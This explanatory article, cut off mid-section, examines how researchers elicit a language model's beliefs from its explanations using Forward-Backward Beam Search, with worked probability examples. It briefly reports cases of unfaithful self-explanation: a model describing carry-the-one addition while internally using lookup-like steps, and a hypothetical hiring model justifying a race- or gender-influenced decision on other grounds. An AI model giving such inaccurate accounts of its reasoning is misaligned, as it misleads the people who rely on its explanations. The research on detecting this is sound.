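# Reading a language model's beliefs from its explanations with forward-backward beam search

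## Stated, held and used beliefs

One line of research looks for the reason behind a large language model's wrong answers in its beliefs, meaning the propositions the model treats as true. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2025), in *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning*, proposed a way to read those beliefs from the model's own explanations. Their method, Forward-Backward Beam Search (FBBS), searches for the wording that best fits between a question and the model's answer. They take that wording to be a belief the model relied on.

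Niwa and colleagues take one example from OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in elementary science. The question asks which animal has the best camouflage in the Sahara and offers a koala, a horned viper, a gyrfalcon and a sloth. The right answer is the horned viper, a desert snake. OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, picked the gyrfalcon, a large falcon of the Arctic. The researchers then put the question and this wrong answer into a prompt and had the model fill in a statement that leads from one to the other. The model wrote that gyrfalcons are common in the Middle East and blend well into Saharan sand.

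Niwa and colleagues read that sentence as the cause of the mistake. Their reading contains three claims, which need different evidence. The first, which nobody disputes, is that OLMo wrote the sentence. That makes it a *stated belief*: a proposition the model writes when asked what leads from a question to an answer. The second is that OLMo treats the sentence as true on other occasions. To test this, someone would have to ask in other words where gyrfalcons live, or set a task that depends on the bird's range, and see whether the Middle East keeps turning up. If it does, the proposition is a *held belief*, one that the model treats as true across wordings, contexts and tasks. The third claim is that the proposition is a *used belief*, one whose presence in the model helped to cause a particular answer. Even a held belief may not have helped to cause this one. Perhaps falcons and deserts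 often occur together in the training text, or OLMo tends to choose option C, and it wrote the sentence about sand only because the prompt called for a reason.

Stated, held and used beliefs do differ in practice. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) wrote system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation) to persuade Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open model, of false facts. The model repeated the facts and used them in related tasks, but often gave them up when a second model argued against them over four turns, so it did not hold them robustly. A model can also use a proposition that doesn't appear in its explanation. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) imagine a model that interviews job candidates, lets race or gender influence its recommendation, and justifies the recommendation entirely on other grounds.

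### Belief, knowledge and belief space

In this literature, a belief is a proposition that the model considers true, whether or not it is correct. Knowledge has to be correct, and philosophers usually require more than that. *Are language models rational?* (2024) describes knowledge as a belief that is true and especially well supported. Niwa and colleagues use "knowledge" more narrowly in their experiments, to mean correct information that the training data directly contain. Because the gyrfalcon sentence is false, it can be a belief but not knowledge on any of these accounts.

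"Considers true" has to be tied to some behaviour. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) expect a system that believes eagles are birds to give the same answer when the question is reworded, and to get the implications right, such as that eagles lay eggs. In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) use a weaker test, in which the model believes a proposition if it answers "yes" when asked whether the proposition is true. They acknowledge that one could also require agreement on paraphrases and implications. The weaker test is quicker, but it also accepts propositions that the model would deny if the question were phrased differently, so a held belief, as defined above, has to pass the stricter test.

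Niwa and colleagues put the idea into set notation. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of all propositions that one can express in ordinary language. A function $\Gamma$ (gamma) takes any proposition $b$ and returns True if the model considers $b$ true, and False otherwise. The *belief space* $\mathcal{B}$ is everything that passes:

$$\mathcal{B} = \{\, b \in \mathcal{S} \mid \Gamma(b) = \text{True} \,\}$$

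To answer a question $x$, the model draws on some part of this space, $\mathcal{B}_x$, and gives the answer $y$ that is most probable given the question and those beliefs. The beliefs in $\mathcal{B}_x$ that contribute to producing $y$ from $x$ form a smaller set, $\mathcal{B}_{x \to y}$. This set is also part of $\mathcal{B}$, so under these definitions the model holds every belief it uses.

Niwa and colleagues write $\mathcal{B}^*_{x \to y}$ for the propositions that their prompt elicits, which are the stated beliefs. The held beliefs are $\mathcal{B}$, and the used beliefs are $\mathcal{B}_{x \to y}$, without the asterisk. If OLMo holds what it wrote about gyrfalcons, the sentence belongs to $\mathcal{B}$, and if the sentence explains the error, it belongs to $\mathcal{B}_{x \to y}$. Neither follows from the fact that the model produced the sentence on request. Niwa and colleagues give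 no procedure for computing $\Gamma$ and report no yes-or-no check on the elicited sentences. They pass over such checks because asking a model whether it considers a proposition true can at best show that the proposition belongs to $\mathcal{B}$, and they want the much smaller set behind one particular answer.

They also divide beliefs by origin. An explicit belief appears directly in the training data. An implicit belief is one the model has put together from several pieces, and it can be false even when every piece is true. In their conceptual illustration, a model combines "fish have gills" with a remark that swallows fly as if swimming, concludes that swallows are fish, and answers that swallows have gills. The wrong answer itself comes from the BeliefBank work, in which a question-answering model answered "yes" when asked whether swallows have gills, then changed to "no" once the prompt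 included the statement that swallows are not fish.

Niwa and colleagues call the swallow proposition a *spurious belief*, meaning a false proposition that the model considers true and that leads it to a wrong answer. To call the gyrfalcon sentence a spurious belief is to claim that it is false, that OLMo holds it, and that it produced the answer. A bird guide can confirm only the first of these claims.

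### How a model scores and searches for text

FBBS builds on the ordinary way of generating text with a model. A model handles text as *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each point it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability after "New Orleans is in" and "banana" a low one. These probabilities are *conditional* because they depend on the text so far. The notation $P(b_t \mid x, b_{<t})$ stands for the probability of token $b_t$ at position $t$, given the question $x$ and the tokens $b_{<t}$ already written.

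The probability of a whole text of $T$ tokens is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. Products of many small numbers soon become tiny, so programs add logarithms instead:

$$\log P(b \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(b_t \mid x, b_{<t})$$

A log-probability measures how likely one string of words is to follow another under the model. It is zero for a certain continuation and more negative for less likely ones. It doesn't measure how true the model takes the words to be, so a familiar falsehood can easily score higher than an awkwardly worded fact.

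The simplest way to find a probable text is *greedy decoding*, which repeatedly appends the most probable next token. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) explains that this can miss the most probable text overall, because that text may begin with a less probable token. *Beam search* reduces this risk by extending several partial texts at once. The number of partial texts it keeps is called the beam width.

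Suppose a model has to add three tokens to "Gyrfalcons", with probabilities invented here for the purpose. For the first token it gives "live" 0.5, "nest" 0.4 and "are" 0.1. After "live" it gives "in" 0.4, with "on" and "near" at 0.3 each. After "nest" it gives "on" 0.9 and "in" 0.1. The likeliest way to go on from "live in" is "deserts", at 0.4, and from "nest on" it is "cliffs", at 0.8. Greedy decoding starts with "live" and ends with "live in deserts", whose probability is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08. Beam search with a width of two goes like this, with natural logarithms in brackets:

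| Step | The two texts the search keeps | The best text it drops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | live (−0.69), nest (−0.92) | are (−2.30) |
| 2 | nest on (−1.02), live in (−1.61) | live on (−1.90) |
| 3 | nest on cliffs (−1.24), live in deserts (−2.53) | nest on ledges (−2.63) |

The winner, "nest on cliffs", has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.288, more than three times that of the greedy result. Dropping "are" did no harm here, because no text beginning with it could have scored above 0.1. In other cases, though, beam search can discard the opening of the best text. A wider beam does not always fix this. *Neural Text Generation* (2017), a practical guide, reports that gains diminish quickly as the beam widens and that a width of 16 may do worse than a width of 8.

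Ordinary beam search has a more basic shortcoming as a way to find the reason behind an answer. It scores each continuation using the question and the words so far, but not the answer. "Gyrfalcons nest on cliffs" can score well because it is fluent, even though it gives no reason to pick the gyrfalcon as the best-hidden animal in the Sahara. Niwa and colleagues designed FBBS to fix this by also scoring how likely the explanation makes the given answer.

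### Faithfulness and plausibility

Models also produce reasons without any special search. A *chain of thought* is reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Because each token depends on the text so far, this reasoning can affect the answer. A *post-hoc explanation* is one that the model writes after the answer is fixed, with that answer in its input. The gyrfalcon sentence is post-hoc, so it cannot have caused the choice. At most, the proposition it expresses was already in the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and influenced the choice from there. Kassner and colleagues warned in 2023 that neither explanations nor chains of thought are guaranteed to express the model's internal beliefs.

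The usual vocabulary for this worry comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the program's real reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, since the judge would be more likely to distrust one that made no sense.

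Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness. People who rate an explanation can only say whether it convinces them, because if they already knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. The gyrfalcon sentence is a poor guide to birds, but it is plausible because it accounts for an error in a very satisfying way. Niwa and colleagues did not have people rate the elicited beliefs, but they name such ratings as future work. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right, even a perfect score from human raters would not show whether OLMo used the proposition.

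*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) concludes that language models' explanations of themselves are plausible by default because of how developers train the models. Faithfulness is much harder to establish. Nobody can watch the decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They would ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful on a given kind of input.

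### Why the used beliefs matter

Knowing the beliefs behind a model's answer is most immediately useful for diagnosis. OLMo might wrongly answer "gyrfalcon" because it has the bird's range wrong, has the wrong picture of the Sahara, or simply favours the third option in a list, and each fault needs a different repair. Niwa and colleagues compared their elicited sentence with the output of training-data attribution, a family of methods that look for the training texts with the most influence on an answer. For the gyrfalcon question, the method returned a sentence to the effect that deserts contain very little food, which is true but does not explain the wrong answer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to attribution, because the full training corpus was too large to search. Niwa and colleagues applied the method only to the supporting facts that come with the question sets, so it could have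 missed a training text about falcons in the desert.

If the diagnosis is that a false proposition about the bird's range produced the answer, weakening that proposition should help with every question that depends on it, whereas training against the single answer "gyrfalcon" might fix only that question. Niwa and colleagues tried both approaches, and also tried suppressing the true sentences that attribution had picked out. Working on the elicited beliefs gave better accuracy on questions outside the training set. It matters to find the proposition the model used, because suppressing one that merely sounds right could leave the fault uncorrected and possibly damage something else.

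Knowing a model's beliefs would also help predict its next error. A model that believes gyrfalcons live in the Middle East should also make mistakes about their prey, their plumage and the climate they tolerate. If it only favours option C, it should make mistakes on questions that have nothing to do with birds. Slocum and colleagues saw the first pattern when they trained Llama 3.3 70B on thousands of synthetic documents in which bakers bake cakes at 450 °F, a hundred degrees too hot. The false temperature affected the model's answers to questions several steps of reasoning away, such as those about a bakery's maintenance budget.

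More capable models seem to be easier to predict in this way. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), found belief-like qualities only to a limited extent. Smolin and Wilder, in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), asked each of nine models about the same uncertain event, such as whether a given patient has kidney disease, using 16 differently framed prompts. They inferred a single number for the model's degree of belief from some of the replies and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, that number ranked the remaining replies correctly in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons; it did much less well for weaker models. OLMo-7B was not among the nine, but its size and age place it closer to the weaker models. The experiment also concerns only held beliefs, since a number that predicts a model's replies very well may not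 be what produced any of them.

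## The most probable text between a question and an answer

Niwa and colleagues elicit a belief with a fill-in prompt. The prompt contains the question, the words "The concise fact to solve the problem is that", a blank, the words "Therefore, the answer is", and an answer, which is the gyrfalcon for the camouflage question. The text the model puts in the blank is its stated belief.

The researchers end the prompt with either the model's own wrong answer, which makes the text in the blank a candidate spurious belief, or the correct answer, which makes it a candidate true belief, such as that horned vipers have sand-coloured scales. These are only candidates because the prompt doesn't check the facts. A true but irrelevant remark could fill the blank before "gyrfalcon", and a model could give a false reason for choosing the viper. The viper sentence also cannot be a used belief, since OLMo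 never gave the viper as its answer. At best, it is a proposition that would have led OLMo to that answer.

A self-query, which asks the model directly whether a statement is true, cannot single out the beliefs behind one answer. Someone also has to think of the statement first, and few people would think to ask whether gyrfalcons blend into Saharan sand. The fill-in prompt starts from the answer, so the text it produces should at least be relevant to it.

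### Forward and backward terms

A great many texts could fill the blank. Call the text before the blank $x$, the text after it $y$, and the filling $b$. Niwa and colleagues look for the filling that, together with the answer, makes the most probable continuation of the question:

$$\arg\max_b P(b, y \mid x) = \arg\max_b \; P(b \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, b)$$

Here "arg max" means the $b$ that makes the expression largest. The two sides are equal because the probability of writing $b$ and then $y$ is the probability of writing $b$ times the probability of writing $y$ after $b$. The forward term, $P(b \mid x)$, is high when the model is likely to write $b$ after the question. The backward term, $P(y \mid x, b)$, is high when $b$ makes the given answer likely.

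Suppose only three texts could fill the blank before "gyrfalcon". The probabilities here are invented, and much larger than those of real sentences:

| Text in the blank | Forward term | Backward term | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horned vipers bury themselves in sand | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Deserts contain very little food | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Gyrfalcons live in the Middle East and match the sand | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.012 |

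The viper sentence is the most natural continuation of the question, but "gyrfalcon" is unlikely to follow it. The gyrfalcon sentence has the lowest forward term but the highest combined score, because it makes "gyrfalcon" sixty times more likely than the viper sentence does.

Bayes' rule gives this product a second meaning. The probability of a filling, given both the question and the answer, is

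$$P(b \mid x, y) = \frac{P(b \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, b)}{P(y \mid x)}$$

The denominator is the total probability of reaching the answer, summed over every possible filling. It is the same for every $b$, so the text with the largest product is also the most probable text given the question and the answer. In the example, the denominator is 0.001 + 0.005 + 0.012 = 0.018, and the gyrfalcon sentence has a probability of 0.012 / 0.018, or about two thirds. Finding the most probable text is a kind of inference to an explanation, much as a doctor weighs how common a disease is against how well it would account for the symptoms.

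The forward term does not depend on the answer. The model proposes words for the blank without seeing "gyrfalcon" further along, and the answer only affects which proposals the search keeps. (The next section explains how this works token by token.) The product therefore favours text that the model might have written without the answer. Showing the model both the question and the answer and asking for the reason would be simpler, but it invites the sort of text people write to defend a conclusion they already have.

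### From the best text to a used belief

To get from the winning text to a used belief, one has to argue roughly as follows:

1. The model is likely to write $b$ after the question.
2. Once $b$ is there, the model is likely to give the answer.
3. Therefore the model used $b$ when it gave the answer.

The search can establish the first two steps, at least in comparison with other texts. The third does not follow, because $b$ is post-hoc. In these experiments the models answer directly from the question, without first seeing $b$. The backward term therefore describes a different run, in which the sentence about sand was already in the context. Even if the sentence makes the answer likely in that run, this is poor evidence that the model originally gave the answer because of what the sentence says.

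In one real case, the first two steps look sound and the third fails. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes how Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The model did part of the work with something like a lookup table, which had an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and did other parts by calculation. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That description is a very natural text to write after the question, and anyone who follows it will get 95. It would presumably do well on both terms, but it leaves out the lookup table.

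The search also returns an explanation even when no proposition about the world produced the answer. If OLMo chose the gyrfalcon because it tends to choose option C, the right explanation would be something like "the third option is usually correct". That is a very unlikely continuation of "The concise fact to solve the problem is that", so the forward term would score it very low, and the search would return some sentence about birds or deserts instead.

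Niwa and colleagues' formula does have a good defence where a model writes its reasoning before it answers. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, worked out the probability theory for this case. They had questions and correct answers to train on, but not the reasoning in between, which they call a rationale. They treated the rationale as a latent variable, meaning something that the data do not show but that helped to produce them. With $z$ for the rationale, the probability of an answer is a sum over every rationale the model might write:

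$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, z)$$

Each term in the sum is the same product that Niwa and colleagues maximise. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to current reasoning models, which write a long trace of thinking before they answer. Bayes' rule reweights the traces that such a model would write anyway in favour of those likely to lead to a correct answer. In these models the trace comes before the answer and is part of how the model reaches it, so it makes sense to ask which trace the answer came from.

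Zhou and colleagues distinguish this sum from the probability that the model gives the answer directly, without any thinking text, because the two can differ. OLMo answered the camouflage question directly, whereas the Bayesian reading concerns a run in which it filled the blank first. Applying this reading to the direct answer requires assuming that a proposition in the model's parameters pushes the answer in the same direction as the same proposition in the prompt. That is plausible, since the same parameters produce both the sentence and the answer, but testing it requires removing the proposition and seeing whether the answer changes.

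A rationale may not support the answer even when the model writes it first and has it as input when answering. In one of Phan and colleagues' examples, a fruit stand sells loquats, which are the cheapest, and plums, which cost less than apples. Their trained model wrote that apples cost more than plums but less than loquats, which would make apples the second most expensive. It then chose the correct option, that plums are the second most expensive.

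### Rival explanations with nearly equal scores

The backward term can only separate explanations if they noticeably change the probability of the answer, and often there is little room to raise it. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the model already gives "gyrfalcon" a probability of 0.90 without an explanation in the prompt. A sentence about the bird's range raises this to 0.92, and one about sandy plumage raises it to 0.91, so the range is the slightly better explanation. But if the forward term is 0.001 for the range and 0.004 for the plumage, the products are 0.00092 and 0.00364, and the plumage scores almost four times as high. A fluent remark that leaves the answer at 0.90 would score higher than both if its forward term were 0.01.

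In such a case the forward term almost entirely determines which explanation wins. An explanation can raise a probability of 0.90 by at most 11 per cent, while forward terms can easily differ by a factor of ten or a hundred. Swapping one word for a synonym that is half as likely lowers the total log-probability over sixty times as much as a drop in the answer's probability from 0.92 to 0.91. The winning sentence may rank first mostly because it is an ordinary thing to say about deserts.

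Length matters for the same reason. Every extra token multiplies the forward term by a number below one, so five more tokens with a probability of 0.5 each divide it by 32. An explanation in two steps, that gyrfalcons live in the Middle East and that Middle Eastern birds are sand-coloured, has to make up for this by making the answer much more likely, which it cannot do if the answer was already likely. Phan and colleagues found a related bias when they tried weighting sampled rationales. Longer rationales tended to get lower weights, and in some runs the rationales shrank until they were empty.

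The most probable text also may not express the most probable proposition, because a proposition's probability is split among its wordings. If a proposition has ten wordings, each with a product of 0.002, its total is 0.02, but each wording scores below a rival proposition's only wording at 0.005. Niwa and colleagues keep only the belief with the highest final score for later stages, so a popular explanation with many phrasings can be discarded.

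One remedy is to sample many explanations and count how often each idea appears. *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (2025), which deals with models that answer questions about images, notes that it is impossible to sample every rationale connecting a question to its answer. Its method samples a fixed number of rationales from a model that has seen only the input, then uses them to estimate each candidate answer's probability. A similar sample from OLMo, sorted by meaning and weighted by how strongly each text led to "gyrfalcon", would show whether the bird's range is the main idea in the explanations or only one of twenty ideas.

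The number of rivals depends partly on how much the answer reveals. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, Korman (2026) trained a separate model to write the reasoning that leads from a question to its known answer. He tested it on Countdown, where four numbers must be combined into an expression that equals a target, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. He then gave the reconstructed reasoning to the original model and measured how often it reached the right answer. Single-attempt success rose from 9 to 45 per cent on hard Countdown problems, but only from 7 to 15 per cent on hard GSM8K problems. Korman thinks one of the main reasons is that a Countdown answer is a whole arithmetic expression, which reveals much of the solution, whereas a GSM8K answer is a single number. An answer such as "Gyrfalcon" reveals even less about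 how the model arrived at it, and "yes" reveals almost nothing.

### When the explanation repeats the answer

On a poster about their work, Niwa and colleagues return to the question of whether swallows have gills. The model answers "yes", and they give the belief behind this answer as "Swallows have gills". This only restates the answer as a full sentence, but it fits the objective extremely well. The backward term is close to 1 because "yes" is almost the only answer that can follow, and the forward term is fairly high because the sentence reuses the question's words. Mathematicians would call this a degenerate solution, one that satisfies the formula but misses its purpose. It might still be what the model believes, since OLMo may simply have stored a false fact about swallows with no further reason behind it. But the sentence doesn't help us decide between that possibility and the more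 interesting one, that the model takes swallows for fish.

The gyrfalcon sentence has some of the same problem. Because the question was about camouflage in the Sahara, the part about blending into the sand comes close to restating the answer. Only the part about the bird's range offers a reason, and the backward term is computed for the whole sentence, so it does not show how much that part contributed to it.

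This problem is usually called answer leakage. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) locates it at the earliest point where a reasoning text explicitly reveals the correct final answer. In competition mathematics, a program can easily detect leakage by searching for the number. Answers to multiple-choice questions may be paraphrased, so a second language model has to judge whether the text reveals them. A second model would be needed here too, because a program that searched for the word "gyrfalcon" would reject every sensible explanation of why the model chose the gyrfalcon.

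Leakage also occurs when researchers train a model to explain known answers. Phan and colleagues trained a model, which they called a guide, to propose a rationale after seeing the correct answer. The guide learned to reason as usual and insert the correct answer at the end. In one problem, a man buys a house for 80,000 dollars, spends 50,000 on repairs and so raises its value by 150 per cent. The guide misread the increase and calculated a loss of 10,000 dollars, then gave the correct profit of 70,000 as its final answer. Its reasoning was almost word for word what the ordinary model wrote without seeing the answer. In one run, the gap between the two models averaged about 0.61 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) over the whole of the reasoning and 42.5 nats over the final answer.

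Newer work has run into the same two faults. Korman's first inverse model tended to ignore the answer it was shown, so he had to add a training term that contrasted reasoning for correct and incorrect answers. He also points out that an inverse model that merely repeated the answer would do very well on his test of whether the reasoning leads back to that answer. Zhou and colleagues changed their training objective partly because a model given the answer may leak it into the reasoning as a shortcut.

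Writing reasoning from a question and its known answer is now called *reverse chain-of-thought generation*, and it is mostly used to produce training data. *CoTranslator* (2026) traces the technique to the Self-Taught Reasoner, a 2022 method that showed a model the answer whenever it had failed to solve the problem unaided. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), Lee, Lee and colleagues ran the cleanest test of how seeing the answer changes the text a model writes. They had Qwen3-8B, an open model, write solutions to the same 935 mathematics problems under two prompts. One prompt gave only the problem, and the other also gave the answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They discarded every solution with a wrong final answer and trained one copy of the model on each set.

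The copy trained on unaided solutions scored 95.1 per cent on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, while the copy trained on solutions written with the answer visible scored 78.9 per cent. When the answer was visible, 47.4 per cent of solutions stated it in the first fifth of the text, compared with 26.6 per cent when it was not. The instruction mattered more than whether the model could see the answer. When Lee and colleagues left the answer visible but told the model to derive it first, the drop in score shrank from 16.2 points to 4.3, and with more neutral instructions it was around one point.

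All the solutions in both sets were correct, so checking the final answer could not have distinguished them. The backward term in FBBS is a softer version of that check, since it measures whether a text leads to the given answer, not how it gets there. However, the result applies only partly to FBBS. Lee and colleagues measured how useful the solutions were for training, not how faithful they were, and they found no loss on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, the kind that make up OpenBookQA.

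Forbidding the model to mention the answer can make the problem worse. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) told a model to reason step by step without revealing the answer until the end. The reasoning then shared fewer words with the answer. But when the researchers compared how certain the model was of each next word with and without the answer in view, they found that the text depended on the answer more than before. They suggest that a model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. They had more success when the model first wrote a bare outline, with steps such as "calculate the ratio", and then filled it in.

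Another of Peng and colleagues' measures is closely related to the backward term. It is the share of the answer's surprise that the explanation removes, where surprise is the answer's negative log-probability after the question alone. If "gyrfalcon" starts at a probability of 0.90, a sentence that raises it to 0.92 removes about a fifth of the surprise, and a restated answer that raises it to 0.999 removes 99 per cent. Niwa and colleagues treat a text that makes the answer this likely as a strong candidate for the belief behind it. Peng and colleagues also expect good reasoning to remove some of the surprise, but they treat a very high share as a sign that the text simply encodes the answer.

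## How Forward-Backward Beam Search works

Because ordinary beam search ignores the answer, it would write exactly the same explanation whether the prompt went on to "gyrfalcon" or to "horned viper". Sun, Lee and Batra (2017), in *Bidirectional Beam Search*, show what is missing by splitting the probability of a whole text at the token that the search is about to choose:

$$P(\text{text}) = P(\text{past}) \cdot P(\text{token} \mid \text{past}) \cdot P(\text{future} \mid \text{past}, \text{token})$$

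Beam search computes the first two factors and leaves out the third, which is equivalent to treating all futures as equally likely. In a fill-in task they are not, because the prompt fixes the words after the blank. Sun and colleagues worked on image captions with a gap in the middle, such as "A man on ___ how to ski". Ordinary beam search filled this gap with words ending in "with a", producing "with a how to ski".

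Computing the third factor exactly would mean trying every possible filling, and there are about 10⁹⁴ of them for a 20-token blank and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. FBBS instead checks the answer at every token, using lookahead. It provisionally completes the explanation to see where each possible next token leads. Running ordinary beam search to the end and then picking the text that makes the answer most likely would also take far less computation than trying every filling, but it works only if at least one of the finished texts supports the answer. For the camouflage question, they might all be about vipers.

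### The four steps

Suppose OLMo has written "The gyrfalcon is commonly found in the" and the given answer is "gyrfalcon". FBBS chooses the next token as follows:

1. It takes the $n$ tokens that OLMo rates most likely to come next, perhaps "Arctic", "north", "Middle" and a few others. The log-probability of each token is its forward score.
2. It appends each token in turn and has OLMo complete the explanation by greedy decoding. It then computes the probability that OLMo would go on to write "Therefore, the answer is gyrfalcon". The logarithm of this probability is the backward score.
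3. It combines the two scores in a weighted average.
4. It keeps the $m$ best candidates and repeats the process for the next position.

"Arctic" probably has a good forward score, since gyrfalcons live there. But a sentence about tundra is a poor reason to pick the gyrfalcon as the best-hidden animal in the Sahara, so "Arctic" should have a lower backward score than "Middle", which begins "Middle East".

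Niwa and colleagues set $n$ to 8 and $m$ to 4. They call $n$ the beam width, although that term normally means the number of texts a search keeps, which here is $m$. The whole procedure looks like this in pseudocode, where α is a setting that controls the weights:

```
input: question text x, answer text y, n = 8, m = 4, α = 0.3

kept = [empty text]
for t = 1, 2, 3, ...
    scored = []
    for each text b in kept:
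        for each of the n likeliest next tokens c after x + b:
            forward  = log P(c | x, b)
            rest     = greedy completion of x + b + c
            backward = log P(y | x, b, c, rest)
            T        = number of tokens in b + c + rest
            λ        = 1 / (1 + exp(α * (2t/T - 1)))
            score    = λ * forward + (1 - λ) * backward
            add (b + c, score) to scored
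    kept = the m texts in scored with the highest scores
    stop if every text in kept is complete
return the text in kept with the highest score
```

Some of the pseudocode is interpretation. Niwa and colleagues describe the steps for a single partial text, so it is an assumption that the search takes eight tokens after each of its four kept texts and ranks all 32 results together. They also run the lookahead to "the end of a sequence" without defining the phrase, which is taken here to mean the end of the explanation. A model that kept writing past that point might well add its own "Therefore, the answer is", followed by a different answer. A later version of their paper reports a test with up to 16 beliefs per question. A search that keeps four texts would not normally yield 16, and they do not explain where the others came from.

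Lookahead makes the missing third factor practical to compute by taking two shortcuts. Sun and colleagues had considered running a beam search after every possible next token but rejected the idea because it would take too much computation. FBBS tries only eight tokens and explores each with one greedy completion instead of a full search. The probability of the answer after a partial text is an average over all the ways the text could continue, and one completion can approximate that average poorly. If OLMo greedily completes "Gyrfalcons are" with "birds of the far north", the token "are" gets a poor backward score, even though "Gyrfalcons are sand-coloured" would have supported the answer very well. The problem shrinks as the text grows because less of it is left to guess, which is a good reason to rely more on the backward score towards the end.

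### How far the weight shifts

Niwa and colleagues do want the emphasis to shift in this way. Early on, they want the forward score to keep the text coherent, and later they want the backward score to make sure that it leads to the answer. The score for a candidate token $b_t$ is

$$S_t = \lambda \log P(b_t \mid x, b_{<t}) + (1 - \lambda) \log P(y \mid x, b_{<t}, b_t)$$

and the forward weight is

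$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(\alpha\left(\frac{2t}{T} - 1\right)\right)}$$

where $t$ is the token's position and $T$ is the length of the explanation after lookahead. Halfway through the text, $2t/T$ equals 1, the exponent is zero and $\lambda$ is exactly one half. At the beginning $\lambda$ is close to $1/(1 + e^{-\alpha})$, and at the end it is $1/(1 + e^{\alpha})$. The researchers tried three values of α, which give these forward weights:

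| α | Start | One quarter | Halfway | Three quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

Niwa and colleagues chose 0.3 because it performed best on questions reserved for tuning. With this value, the emphasis shifts only slightly from forward to backward. A one-point difference in backward score counts 0.74 times as much as a one-point difference in forward score at the start, and 1.35 times as much at the end. For the forward score to carry nine tenths of the weight at the start, α would have to be about 2.2. Since 0.3 gave the flattest of the three schedules, a constant weight of one half might have worked just as well, but they report no test of that.

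The spread of scores across candidates probably affects the ranking more than $\lambda$ does. When the model already favours the answer, the backward scores barely differ, so the forward score decides the ranking at any weight in the table. If the answer's probability after lookahead varies between 0.1 and 0.6, the backward score meaningfully affects the ranking from the first token.

This assumes that $T$ counts the whole explanation. Niwa and colleagues define it as the sequence length generated during lookahead, which could also mean only the newly added tokens. Counting the whole explanation makes more sense, because otherwise the formula would divide by zero at the last token, where lookahead has nothing left to add. It also puts the balance point in the middle of the text. If $T$ counted only the new tokens, the shift would be drastic, with $\lambda$ falling to 0.18 at the fifteenth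 token of a 20-token explanation and below 0.01 at the eighteenth.

### Choosing between "fish" and "birds"

The FBBS poster uses illustrative numbers to show how the method chooses one token. The question is whether swallows have gills, the given answer is "yes", and the explanation so far is "swallows are". The two candidates for the next token are "fish", which lookahead continues with "equipped with", and "birds", which it continues with "that breathe".

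| Next token | Forward probability | Backward probability | Forward score | Backward score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fish | 0.08 | 0.6 | −2.53 | −0.51 | −1.40 |
| birds | 0.07 | 0.1 | −2.66 | −2.30 | −2.46 |

The combined scores use natural logarithms and a forward weight of 0.44. For "fish", the score is 0.44 × (−2.53) + 0.56 × (−0.51) = −1.40. Niwa and colleagues print the scores −1.4 and −2.5 on the poster without giving the weight. A weight near 0.44 reproduces both. The formula on the poster omits the factor $1 - \lambda$, but no single weight gives both scores without it. With α at 0.3, the forward weight doesn't fall to 0.44 until about nine tenths of the way through an explanation, but this choice comes near the beginning. If "fish" were the third of ten tokens, the weight would be 0.53 and the scores would be −1.6 and −2.5, which puts the candidates in the same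 order.

"Fish" scores 1.06 higher than "birds", and 1.00 of that difference comes from the backward score. "Birds" would need a forward probability almost ten times that of "fish" to score higher at this weight, but only six times under the objective itself.

The example is limited because "fish" also has the higher forward probability, so a search that ignored the answer would have narrowly preferred it too. Lookahead turns this near tie into a clear win but doesn't change the winner. In a search that keeps four texts, "birds" might also survive this step. It could then lose later, or recover if the search found a continuation such as "birds with gills".

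### How the score differs from the objective

The objective from the previous section, written with logarithms, adds up the forward scores of all the tokens in the explanation and then adds the log-probability of the answer:

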